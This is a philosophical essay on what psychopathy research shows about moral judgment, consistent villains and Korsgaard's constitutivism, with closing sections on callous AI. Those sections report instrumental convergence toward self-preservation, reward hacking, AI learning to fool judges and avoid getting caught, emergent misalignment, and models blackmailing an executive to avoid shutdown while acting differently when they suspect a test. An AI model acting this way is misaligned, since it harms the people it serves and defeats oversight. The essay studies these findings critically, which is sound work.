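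There is also a more direct argument for a single condition. *The super-ordinate nature of the psychopathy checklist-revised* (2007) points out that the four facets are significantly correlated and suggests that one broader factor unites them. This correlation is why a man with zero on all the affective items would be so unusual. But traits can be correlated without having a common cause within the person. For instance, recklessness can get a boy into a violent gang, and life in the gang can make him callous.

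Larsen has explored another defense, that the checklist admits too many people who aren't really psychopaths. Suppose only half the men above the cutoff have the emotional deficit, and those men differ from other prisoners by 0.8 standard deviations on some moral task. The average difference for the whole group would be 0.4, and researchers would need about 100 men in each group to detect it reliably, instead of about 25. This could explain many null results. Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan report that Larsen proposed removing the false cases with exclusion criteria based on psychopaths' supposed moral deficits. But if researchers exclude everyone whose moral psychology seems normal, they will find moral deficits in whoever is left. They would need to select people by something else, such as a weak response to distress, and then test their moral judgment.

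A better defense is to treat psychopathy as a matter of degree. Gillespie and colleagues cite evidence that it lies on a continuum, with similar patterns inside and outside prison. Researchers can then measure each trait separately in large samples and test whether people with more of it judge differently. This approach doesn't depend on whether 30 is the right cutoff or whether everyone above it has the same condition.

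However, results about differences in degree don't automatically extend to people at the extreme. If students with less compassion give slightly less weight to the norm against killing, it doesn't follow that someone with no compassion would give it no weight, because he might rely on reasoning or habit instead. Researchers have to study people with no compassion to find out how much weight they give the norm.

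### Which inferences survive?

In 2018, Maibom concluded that most grand claims that psychopathy settles old debates in moral philosophy are overblown. She had once used psychopaths to defend rationalism against Nichols, but now thought that neither side could simply say that psychopaths lack empathy or practical reason. She argued that they have subtle deficits in both emotion and decision-making, and that research that mixes primary and secondary psychopaths can't show how each deficit affects moral judgment. She recommended revising theories of reason and emotion instead of making psychopaths fit Hume's theory or Kant's.

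Philosophers can still use much of the research if, in any argument about psychopaths, they replace the word "psychopath" with a description of what researchers measured and check whether the conclusion still follows.

Claims about degree are often still supported when restated in terms of what was measured, but claims about a missing capacity usually aren't. "People who report more callous and manipulative traits are less sensitive to moral norms" describes what the CNI studies measured, and it is some evidence that caring about others and respecting norms are connected. But "Psychopaths judge normally, so moral judgment doesn't require remorse" becomes "men who scored 30 on a list of 20 traits judge normally, so moral judgment doesn't require remorse". That conclusion doesn't follow, because some of the men may feel remorse.

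Nichols's argument by elimination fails for a similar reason. He needs the same people to have defective moral judgment, sound reasoning and a weak response to suffering. Researchers found evidence for each of these traits in different groups of high scorers, and the groups may have had little in common besides their scores.

One person who sincerely makes moral judgments but is wholly unmoved by them would be enough for the argument against internalism, so psychopathy need not be a single condition. But a high score on a psychopathy measure can't show that anyone is such a person. Researchers would have to establish his sincerity and indifference directly, and once they had, whether he was a psychopath wouldn't matter to the argument.

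## Do psychopaths show that a consistent villain is possible?

Justificatory rationalists think everyone who acts immorally makes some mistake. They are wrong if there could be a consistent villain, someone with cruel or indifferent ends who makes no error of fact or reasoning. Unlike an amoralist, a consistent villain need not make any moral judgments. He may think talk of right and wrong is nonsense, so it doesn't matter here whether psychopaths mean it when they call an act wrong.

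The best-known consistent villain is imaginary. In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) discussed an ideally coherent Caligula, who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, his aims fit together, and he always takes the best means to them.

The philosopher Sharon Street took up the example because it seems to pose a problem for her own theory, which holds that people's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, given the facts. On this theory, if Caligula values torture and none of his other values count against it, he has a reason to torture people for fun. Many philosophers think this shows that the theory is false. Street accepts that he would have such a reason, but thinks this is less shocking once we imagine in detail how unlike any human being he would have to be. Her theory also implies that everyone else has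 strong reasons to stop him.

### Why Caligula might be inconsistent after all

Gibbard was responding to Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), which implies that Caligula can't be fully coherent. Korsgaard is a constitutivist, so she starts from what it is to be an agent. She argues that a person who can reflect has to decide whether a desire gives him a reason to act. He decides by considering who he takes himself to be, such as a father or an emperor. But he needs a conception of himself only because he is a creature who must have reasons to act. If he takes any of his reasons seriously, he must therefore value being such a creature. Korsgaard also thinks that reasons are public, so one person's reasons have a claim on other people too. So if Caligula values being such a creature himself but denies the value of this in his victims, his values conflict, whether or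 not he notices.

The step from valuing one's own agency to valuing everyone's is the hardest to defend. A tennis player who wants to win can see that her opponent has just as good a reason to want the same, without taking that as a reason to help her opponent. Korsgaard imagines a victim who asks his tormentor, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" She thinks the tormentor must admit that he would resent it, and that resentment implies that other people have a reason not to do it. Caligula could answer that he would hate it and fight back, but that his torturer would not be making a mistake.

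The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, raised the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor. The Mafioso has a firm conception of himself and takes his reasons from it, but the code requires him to do terrible things. Korsgaard replied that he would give up the role if he kept reflecting on it. Her reply is partly a prediction about people, so we can ask whether any real person has kept reflecting and remained a villain.

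### What a real person would have to show

Someone who was a consistent villain in real life would have to meet five conditions:

- His main ends stay much the same over the years.
- He chooses good means to them and changes his plans when they go badly.
- He understands moral claims well enough to explain why people accept them and to apply them to new cases.
- He has no false belief that affects how he treats people, such as the belief that his victims don't mind.
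- He remains cruel or indifferent after thinking hard about what he does to his victims and about the best arguments for stopping.

The fourth condition can cover only beliefs that both sides know how to check. A rationalist can't use it to disqualify Caligula from the start for believing that his victims' pain gives him no reason to stop, because the two sides disagree about whether that belief is false.

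Prisoners with high checklist scores are mostly poor candidates for a consistent villain. Wonderly reports that Kennett and Steve Matthews think psychopaths are "very implausibly viewed as rationally unified agents", because they have short attention spans, poor self-control and little idea of what would be good for them. Kennett and Matthews later added that psychopaths are bad at "mental time travel", which is imagining oneself in the past or future. Someone who is bad at this will find it hard to keep to a plan that takes years.

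This description can't be true of every psychopath, since the average deficit on the learning tasks is small and many individuals do well. Some prisoners may therefore choose means as well as anyone else, but they also have to meet the other conditions. One rapist whom Wonderly quotes said his victims got their names in the paper and that "some of them thanked me". If he believed he had done them a favor, he was wrong about the facts and fails the fourth condition. If he was only boasting, we can't infer his beliefs from the remark. The fifth condition is even harder to check, because an interview records what a prisoner thinks now, not what he would think after long reflection.

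### Psychopaths who stay out of prison

Prisoners have all had at least one plan go wrong, so psychologists have looked for "successful" psychopaths, who have the same personality but avoid its usual consequences. Cleckley described some in *The Mask of Sanity*, including a respected physician who lied to and manipulated people. Cleckley considered such cases incomplete forms of the disorder.

Ishikawa and colleagues (2001), in *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*, compared 13 successful psychopaths, 16 unsuccessful ones and 26 non-psychopaths. They recruited all of them from temporary employment agencies, where they expected to find more psychopaths than usual. They counted a psychopath as successful if he had no criminal convictions. The successful psychopaths did better on the Wisconsin card sorting task than either of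 the other groups, and their hearts reacted more strongly to stress. The unsuccessful psychopaths' hearts reacted less strongly than those of the non-psychopaths.

If this result is right, some people with high psychopathy scores adapt to new rules better than average. That would support the argument for a consistent villain, because it would show that callousness need not come with poor reasoning. But a study with 13 successful psychopaths and 26 others has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or more. Small studies that do find significant differences also tend to overestimate their size. And a man who works out the rule in a card game may still have no settled aim in life. He may also have avoided a criminal conviction by luck.

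*Successful and Unsuccessful Psychopaths* (Gao and Raine, 2010) reviewed this study, which came from Raine's own group, and others on psychopaths outside prison. Several of the others had samples as small as Ishikawa's, and many participants had been in trouble with the law.

| How researchers found the participants | High scorers outside prison | Trouble with the law | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
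| Advertisement for "charming, aggressive, carefree people" | 28 | 64% arrested, 18% convicted | 46% had received outpatient psychiatric care |
| The same advertisement, used by another team | 15 | 93% of all participants had been incarcerated | Worse than low scorers at a card game |
| Personality test given to medical students | 8 | 88% arrested | More impulsive than other students |
| Temporary employment agencies | 13 | No convictions | Better than others at card sorting |
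| Temporary employment agencies, new sample | 23 | No convictions | Normal brain response to target sounds |
| Local employment centers | 16 | Classed as non-criminal | Worse than others at recognizing fear |

Gao and Raine propose that successful psychopaths plan at least as well as other people and get what they want by deceit instead of violence. They call this model "very preliminary". The model depends heavily on the employment agency studies, since most of the other research found some of the same weaknesses as in prisoners. They found only descriptions of individual cases for executives and other professionals, who are the most promising candidates for a villain with a stable career.

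The word "successful" adds to the difficulty. Persson and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy*, found six definitions in the literature:

- having no conviction
- not being in prison
- having high social status
- being a serial killer who has escaped detection for a long time
- refraining from serious antisocial behavior
- being highly intelligent

They point out that if success means not being in prison, an imprisoned psychopath becomes successful the day he is released. None of the definitions requires him to have consistent aims or true beliefs. A man who refrains from serious antisocial behavior may not be a villain.

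Persson and Lilienfeld also surveyed 591 people. Bolder people tended to have higher social status, and people with less self-control tended to have lower status. Meanness, which includes callousness, was associated with poorer personality functioning. Boldness was therefore the trait most closely associated with success, and a bold person can also be kind. Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld (2014), in *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath*, open with Sir Richard Burton, a fearless and charismatic Victorian explorer. Even many such men wouldn't show that a person can be both coherent and callous. Another review, *Successful Psychopathy*, says that rigorous evidence linking psychopathic traits to success at work or with other people has "thus far been minimal".

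A longitudinal study gives a better idea of how a psychopathic person might become more prudent. Emily Lasko and David Chester used data on 1,354 adolescent offenders followed for seven years. Those who had more psychopathic traits at the start improved faster in controlling their impulses and aggression, especially if they reoffended less. Some of this may be because they started with less self-control and had more room to improve. According to PsyPost's *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates successful from unsuccessful psychopaths* (2021), the successful offenders still ended with less self-control than their more prosocial peers. But if they gained self-control without coming to care more about other people, then a person can become more prudent while remaining callous. Researchers would have to measure callousness again at the end of the study to find out whether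 this happened.

### Indifference and cruelty

Caligula wants people to suffer, whereas an indifferent man doesn't mind whether they do. If robbing a woman and borrowing from her would bring in the same money at the same risk, the indifferent man has no preference between them, while Caligula prefers whichever hurts her more. Wonderly observes that real psychopaths, unlike those in films, are "not especially sadistic". Hare's psychopath, for example, hit the gas station attendant because he wanted beer.

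Recent evidence on indifference comes from Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025), in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*. They studied 288 adults who scored in about the top 5 percent on the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure and 427 who scored lower. Each participant named seven people, ranging from the person closest to them to a near stranger, and made nine choices about each. In every choice, the participant could take $75 and give the other person $75, or keep a sum for themselves alone. That sum fell from $155 to $75 over the nine choices. Nero and colleagues used the answers to estimate how much a participant would give up for each person, and fitted them to a curve:

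v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount the participant would give up, N is the other person's social distance, from 1 to 100, and V₀ is the starting value. The higher k is, the faster concern declines with distance. If V₀ is $80, someone with a k of .05 would give up about $76 for the closest person and $13 for a stranger. With a k of .15, the amounts would be about $70 and $5. People with more psychopathic traits had higher values of k, and these higher values partly accounted for the antisocial behavior they reported.

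This study is much larger than the studies of successful psychopaths, and its participants lived in the community. But it can't identify a Caligula. In the last of the nine choices, the participant gets $75 either way and decides only whether the other person also gets $75. An indifferent person has no reason to prefer either option, while a spiteful one would refuse to share. Yet anyone who always refuses is scored as willing to give up nothing, whether out of spite or indifference. To measure cruelty, researchers would have to let participants pay to make someone else worse off.

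Serial killers look more like Caligula, because some of them plan cruel acts for years. Gao and Raine report that many in one English study were married with stable family lives. They also cite a review in which 61 of 63 male serial killers met the checklist's criteria for psychopathy. They call such men "semi-successful". But they define serial killers partly by their search for sexual or psychological gratification, so a killer may cause suffering to get a feeling of power. He may also regard his desire as a compulsion he would rather not have, in which case his ends are inconsistent. Persson and Lilienfeld note that the killers researchers can identify have usually been caught.

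A coherent villain who was merely indifferent to other people would be enough to refute Korsgaard, who thinks any coherent agent must value other people's humanity. Research on psychopaths is therefore relevant to her claim even though it has found nobody like Caligula. He would be a more extreme case, and a man who merely ignores other people's suffering is little evidence that anyone could coherently make causing it the aim of his life.

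### What would follow from finding one, or finding none

Finding one person who met all five conditions would prove that a consistent villain is possible. *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (Cummiskey, 2011) credits Korsgaard with defending "the rational necessity of morality", and a necessary truth can have no exceptions. Nobody has documented such a person, and the studies of successful psychopaths tested only one or two of the conditions.

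Failing to find a consistent villain would prove much less than finding one. Biologists know of no species of mammal with six legs, but a six-legged mammal isn't a contradiction. Consistent villains would be rare for ordinary reasons. In the small groups in which humans evolved, someone who cared about nobody would have made a poor ally, and most parents spend years teaching their children not to hurt people. The same early problems might make a child both callous and impulsive, even if neither trait follows from the other. A coherent villain would also have good reason not to volunteer for a study. So even if every callous person researchers tested turned out to be muddled, constitutivists would have only weak evidence that callousness is incoherent.

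Finding a consistent villain also wouldn't refute every rationalist. Wonderly notes that some philosophers distinguish structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together, from responding to the reasons one has. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that a rational creature could understand that an act will injure others and still judge that this is no reason against it, but that such a person is open to moral criticism. A rationalist who agrees can say that Caligula, like Nichols's Martians, has missed a reason, even if he is coherent. But she could then no longer derive moral reasons from coherence.

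### Is the villain a defective agent?

Constitutivists can reply that an apparent villain isn't a proper agent. Like conditional internalists who call an amoralist irrational, they then have to identify the defect without mentioning morality. According to Wonderly, Kennett and Matthews do this by arguing that the capacities that hold a person's life together over time are the same ones that make him responsive to moral claims, and they conclude that rational amoral agents are unlikely to exist. If they are right, callous people should also break resolutions, drop projects and neglect their own future, even when researchers have not selected them for impulsiveness. This prediction would fail if some successful psychopaths turned out to run their lives as well as anyone for twenty years. A constitutivist who then said that their indifference itself made them defective agents would only be protecting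 the theory, because nothing a villain did could count against it.

Ramirez (2015), in *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath*, gives a reason to doubt that a single set of capacities handles every kind of reason. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold people responsible for their actions if they can recognize reasons (receptivity) and act on them (reactivity). They think that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that someone who can act on one good reason could act on any other. Ramirez argues that cases of psychopathy suggest otherwise, and that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two systems. If self-interest and morality were handled by different systems, someone could be excellent at reasoning about his own interests but hopeless at moral reasoning.

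This would make a prudent villain more likely, but he might have trouble with the third condition. If he can't recognize moral considerations at all, he hasn't understood the claims he ignores, so his indifference doesn't come from having considered them. Watson gives psychopaths more credit than this. According to Wonderly, he thinks they can't see moral demands as anything more than pressure, but they can reflect in complex ways and "get behind" the harm they do, which no animal can. A psychopath like this would understand what he was doing to his victim but not why she thought she had a claim against him.

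Ramirez also argues that Fischer and Ravizza's answer to this kind of case assumes that people's reasons depend on their own motives, a question on which they meant to stay neutral. Calling a prudent villain defective raises the same problem, because it assumes that his victim's pain gives him a reason to stop even if he doesn't care about her.

Korsgaard doesn't have to predict any visible defect in a villain such as Caligula. If her argument works, he is committed to valuing his victims just as someone who accepts the axioms of geometry is committed to its theorems. A person can accept the axioms, deny a theorem and still live a long, well-organized life. Her argument would then be neither weakened by successful psychopaths nor supported by disorganized ones in prison, and it would depend entirely on the step from valuing one's own agency to valuing everyone else's.

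The philosopher David Enoch has asked why a villain should care, even if that step is sound. Suppose Korsgaard shows that nobody counts as an agent without valuing other people. Caligula could say that he is content to be a "shmagent", Enoch's word for something that plans and acts much as agents do but isn't bound by their norms. Constitutivists usually answer that he can't opt out, because asking for a reason to be an agent is itself something agents do. That is a good answer for norms he can't do without, such as taking the means to his ends, because ignoring them would frustrate his own plans. A norm that he could ignore for a lifetime while his plans succeeded would be much harder to defend as part of what it is to act.

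## What do psychopaths show about capable AI without concern for others?

A consistent villain could also be an artificial intelligence (AI). Some philosophers and computer scientists worry that people will build an AI that plans better than any living person and has no concern for anyone. Unlike the coherent Caligula, who wanted his victims to suffer, it might harm people only because they were in its way.

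The best-known argument that a capable AI could lack concern for others comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples of such goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

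Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is less than many rationalists mean by "reason". He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning.

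The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with justificatory rationalism. A Kantian can say that a machine that kills people to make paperclips acts contrary to reason, and Bostrom can agree while holding that the machine would be very effective at making them. Constitutivists who call the villain a defective agent can also accept the thesis, since the defect need not make him less effective.

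Indifference would be dangerous because of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips needs metal and electricity, and it will make fewer if someone switches it off.

### Would enough intelligence bring moral concern?

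Rationalists have a reason to hope that machines more intelligent than people would also be more moral. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attribute to Kant the view that higher levels of rationality or intelligence bring better insight into morality and more motivation to follow it. But this hope depends on intelligence bringing rationality in Kant's sense, and Parfit's man is a reason to doubt that it must.

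Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, presents an argument that intelligence and morality are connected, although he rejects the conclusion that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Intelligent people tend to learn and reason better, and this should hold for morality too. As evidence, he cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Aaronson's observation is weak evidence about an intelligent machine that never cared about anybody, because these scientists had human feelings and upbringings. Their intelligence may have helped them see that Nazi claims were false, or that a policy would hurt people they already cared about.

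Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for fearing AI trades on two meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, that is, a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think the first premise is true only of general intelligence, the broad human ability that includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, and that the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal an agent has been given. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a machine that could take over the world would need to think like the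 general. If a Go-playing program is intelligent enough to work out that being turned off would prevent it from winning, they see no principled reason why it couldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could consider this thought and reject it. A paperclip maker could only judge whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal by the number of paperclips that would result. By that standard, changing its goal would usually be a mistake. It might change under duress, for example if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy it but offered to maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips in return for its cooperation. But if it changed simply because it had found a worthier goal, Häggström thinks its goal was never just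 to make paperclips. He concedes that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes a machine can have a stable goal of that kind.

Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals and change them, but people usually do so in light of something else they care about. A lawyer may decide her career matters less than she thought because she already loves the children she seldom sees. Reflection would change the goals of someone with no such attachment much less. Kennett would answer that a concern for reasons can move people even without empathy, but she also thinks psychopaths can be intelligent and lack this concern. So even her kind of rationalism gives no assurance that an intelligent machine would have it.

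Häggström thinks the paperclip maker would reliably give up its goal only if strong forms of three contested philosophical claims were all true. Evidence about psychopaths is much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

| Claim | What it must guarantee | What psychopaths can show |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Some moral claims are objectively true | Nothing |
| Moral cognitivism | Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which ones | Little, since learning what other people condemn is not the same as learning what is objectively wrong |
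| Moral internalism | Any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows them acts on them | A possible counterexample, if an intelligent psychopath knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway |

Häggström's internalism is much stronger than the motivational internalism that philosophers have tested on psychopaths. Most motivational internalists require only that someone who judges an act wrong feel some faint reluctance to do it, and that reluctance would do little to protect us from a machine with one overwhelming goal. Bostrom similarly says the orthogonality thesis could be true even if beliefs alone can motivate, provided that an agent could have desires strong enough to override that motivation.

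Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They think anyone who relies on this possibility has to defend it separately, and they ask whether a superintelligent machine with no motivation at all would be dangerous. It probably wouldn't be, but a machine that lacked only moral motivation would still have its other goals.

A machine that did act on objective moral truths might not be safe for humans either. Häggström points out that if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, a perfectly moral machine might turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

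### The argument from analogy

Psychopaths seem to offer a quicker way to reject the rationalist hope:

1. Some psychopaths understand that hurting people is wrong and are not moved by it.
2. So understanding morality does not guarantee concern for other people.
3. A capable machine could also understand morality.
4. So it could lack concern for other people too.

The first premise is not well supported. Psychopaths who call an act wrong may be making "inverted-commas" judgments, which only report what other people call wrong, and most of the evidence suggests that their response to others' distress is weak rather than absent. But the argument doesn't need a premise this strong. A swindler can know what his victim feels and what other people will think of him, and give this very little weight. This shows that someone can know a good deal about morality without much concern for others. A machine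 that could only report what people call wrong would also be just as dangerous as one that sincerely judged its actions wrong and harmed people anyway.

The inference from people to machines needs more support. It is easier to see how a machine could lack concern for others than how a person could, because people normally have that concern and its absence has to be explained. Bostrom observes that all human minds are close neighbors among the minds that could exist. His example is the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose brains would look nearly identical side by side. Psychopaths belong to the same small group. They want money, sex and admiration, and they dislike pain. A machine might want none of these things, so one without concern for others could probably be much stranger than a psychopath. Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend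 on the existence of psychopaths.

### Is a machine without feelings a sociopath?

Other writers go further and say that AI already resembles a sociopath, a word often used interchangeably with "psychopath". Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Science Robotics* that attempts to give machines empathy have focused on recognizing emotions and performing suitable responses. They think that leaving out feeling in this way promotes sociopathic behavior, and they propose machines that are artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. Damasio, whose work on bodily feelings and decisions Coates used to defend rationalism, is a co-author. In its description of this research, the University of Southern California's Dornsife college calls AI agents sociopathic "by their very nature". It adds that human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to them, whereas AI has no fear of pain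 or death to restrain it.

The pattern these researchers describe, good recognition with little feeling, is the one Bollard attributes to psychopaths. But a lack of feeling isn't enough to make something a sociopath, since a pocket calculator has no feelings either. A lack of empathy matters in people because they have other motives that empathy would normally restrain. Whether a machine without feelings is dangerous depends on what it does, since it might pursue its own goal at other people's expense or follow instructions to protect them.

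Making machines vulnerable may also be the wrong remedy. Damasio's evidence concerned how feelings guide people's decisions about their own interests, and a machine that feared damage to itself might learn to be prudent without learning to care about anyone else. Human psychopaths are vulnerable too, yet they lack concern for others. A fearful machine would also have another reason to stop people from switching it off. The proposal therefore depends on its other half, full empathy, and on some way of connecting the machine's own vulnerability to other people's.

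### Byrnes's ruthless sociopath

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) uses the comparison differently in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). By a ruthless sociopath he means an AI that would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its ends, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. His argument starts with how an AI could do something as difficult as running a company for years or inventing a new science, not with human sociopaths. It couldn't succeed by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

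One is what he calls consequentialism, meaning a way of choosing actions, not the ethical theory. The AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfill them. Programmers often produce such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Byrnes thinks these systems are ruthless by default, because they exploit any gap between the reward and what the programmers wanted. A system whose objective is to make someone happy might find that drugging him by force works best. A system that loses reward whenever someone catches it in a lie may learn only to avoid getting caught. On Blair's theory, a child who is unmoved by other people's distress similarly has little reason not to hit his sister when no adult is watching.

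The other explanation is imitation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn to predict human writing. Byrnes thinks nearly all their abilities come from this stage, and that they aren't ruthless by default because they imitate people, most of whom aren't ruthless. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. In his view, either language models will never become superintelligent and some other kind of AI will, or developers will find a way to make language models much more consequentialist. He expects ruthlessness in both cases unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

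Evolution did find a way to keep most people from being ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, and he credits human consequentialism with the invention of language, science and industry. His argument therefore implies that a very capable agent need not be callous, but that concern for others has to be built in separately, and that nobody yet knows how to do this. Psychopaths fit this account fairly well, since they have ordinary human abilities but seem to have less concern for others.

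Commenters on Byrnes's post dispute his account of language models. One points out that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train these models, so their abilities may depend less on imitation than he thinks. If so, models that already depend partly on consequentialism are less ruthless than he would predict. Another thinks it more than 50 percent likely that character training, in which developers train a model to act as a good and honest assistant, would keep even very capable models considerate.

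Byrnes answers that character training works only because of patterns in human writing, such as that someone who promises to be honest usually goes on to be honest. If everyone who wrote "I'm gonna be honest" then told a lie, the same training would produce a liar. A model that kept learning from its own discoveries would depend less and less on human writing, so he expects the training to stop working. Developers could use a second AI to judge the model's conduct, but he thinks a powerful learner would find ways to fool a judge that never changed.

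Another objection is that people keep their values while learning to be more effective, because they notice when a project conflicts with what they care about. For example, a doctor who opens a clinic to help the poor may notice that she has begun turning them away. An AI with good values might correct itself in the same way, but only if it kept caring about those values as it learned. Byrnes admits that both sides are arguing about a vaguely described system, and he doubts that language models could ever learn in the open-ended way he has in mind. His conclusion therefore depends on how future systems will learn, which evidence about psychopaths can't settle.

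### Would a callous machine also be imprudent?

A callous machine would be less dangerous if it also planned badly, as many psychopaths in prison do. But psychologists explain the prisoners' poor planning by pointing to narrow attention, impulsiveness, and perhaps years of drug use, and a machine need not have any of these problems. Unlike Cleckley's patient Max, a program that schemed its way to freedom would have no reason to fight unless fighting served its goal.

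Prison samples also make the comparison misleading, because they select for people whose plans failed, whereas developers keep and sell systems that finish their tasks. So we can learn very little from the average psychopath in prison about how well a callous AI would plan.

Kennett and Matthews see a link between a unified life and responsiveness to morality, but their case is about human agency, and even there the evidence is mixed. If the link held for every possible agent, a machine that ignored other people would also have trouble keeping to its goals. Bostrom argues that an intelligent machine would instead try to protect its goals from change, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

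### From possible to likely

None of this shows that a callous machine is likely. Bostrom says only that most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and he leaves open how hard it would be to build any particular one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is probable. It adds that this may have led people to give work on AI too high a priority.

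About 1 percent of people may be psychopaths, but that figure is a product of human genes and childhoods and has no bearing on how many AI systems will be callous. That depends on how developers train them. Suppose that an AI's goals change as it reflects. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could end up with almost any goals, while strong claims that every intelligent machine would be moral imply that all such machines would end up with the same ones. Häggström describes a middle position, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. There might be a limited number of stable goals, some much better for us than others, and an AI's starting point would determine which of them it ended up with.

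### Considerate conduct without human feelings

Language models make the question less hypothetical. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* had been surprised that Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model, had become so capable "while still behaving friendly and corrigibly" (a corrigible system lets people correct it). If the model has no feelings, as most people assume, considerate behavior doesn't require them.

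Language models are the closest thing anyone has built to May's android without emotions, so their moral answers seem to be a problem for sentimentalists. But the models learned from text written by people with feelings, so a sentimentalist can say that their answers derive from those feelings.

A better test of sentimentalism would be an AI that had never encountered human moral opinions and still arrived at something like them by reasoning. No language model comes close to meeting that condition, but these models do suggest that a system can apply moral concepts to many ordinary cases without feeling whatever people feel when they apply them. Sentimentalists who think feeling is necessary only for the origin of moral concepts can easily accept this, but it is harder to accept for anyone who thinks every competent use of a moral concept depends on the user's own feelings.

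Considerate conduct in these models can also be fragile. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

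When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hand over such code without a warning. In a follow-up at OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside the model linked both to these harmful answers and to text about morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behavior.

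These experiments are evidence that a model's conduct depends on its training, but they fit poorly with the comparison to psychopaths. Psychopaths have usually been callous since childhood, and teaching an adult to do shoddy work is not known to cause psychopathy. The retrained model also answered most of the questions acceptably, and its hostile answers may have been closer to role-play than to real malice.

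### Judgments and choices in language models

Psychopaths raise the question of whether someone can call an act wrong and do it anyway. Researchers can test this in a language model by giving it a task. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model managed email for an invented company and found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then attempted it.

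There are several reasons not to treat this as a judgment–action gap, although it resembles one. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to stop the shutdown. The model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its choice. It may also have been completing the story suggested by details such as the affair and the deadline. In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This difference suggests that a moral test may be unreliable if the model can recognize it. Newer models may also behave quite differently from those of 2025.

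Asking a language model whether hitting a classmate is wrong would be even less informative than asking a psychopath. Its training data probably include Blair's stories, the trolley cases and thousands of discussions of both, so it could give the standard answers without being able to apply the ideas to anything else. Some of the tests that would help with psychopaths would work better here:

- Researchers could write new cases and change one detail at a time. A competent judge should change her verdict when Grace believes the powder is poison, but not when Grace becomes Helen.
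- They could ask why a familiar rule has the exceptions it has, then check whether the model applies the same explanation to an unfamiliar rule.
- They could compare what a model says about an act with what it does when a task gives it the chance to perform the act, without any sign that the task is a test.

A model can take such tests thousands of times, so small samples need not be a problem. Passing the first two would be good evidence that it can apply moral concepts, but would not show that it gives other people's interests any weight when it acts, since an AI that had to deceive its operators would also need to understand morality well. The third comes closer to measuring concern, but a model that behaved well throughout might still behave badly in a situation nobody had thought to test.

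### Why a language model can't be diagnosed

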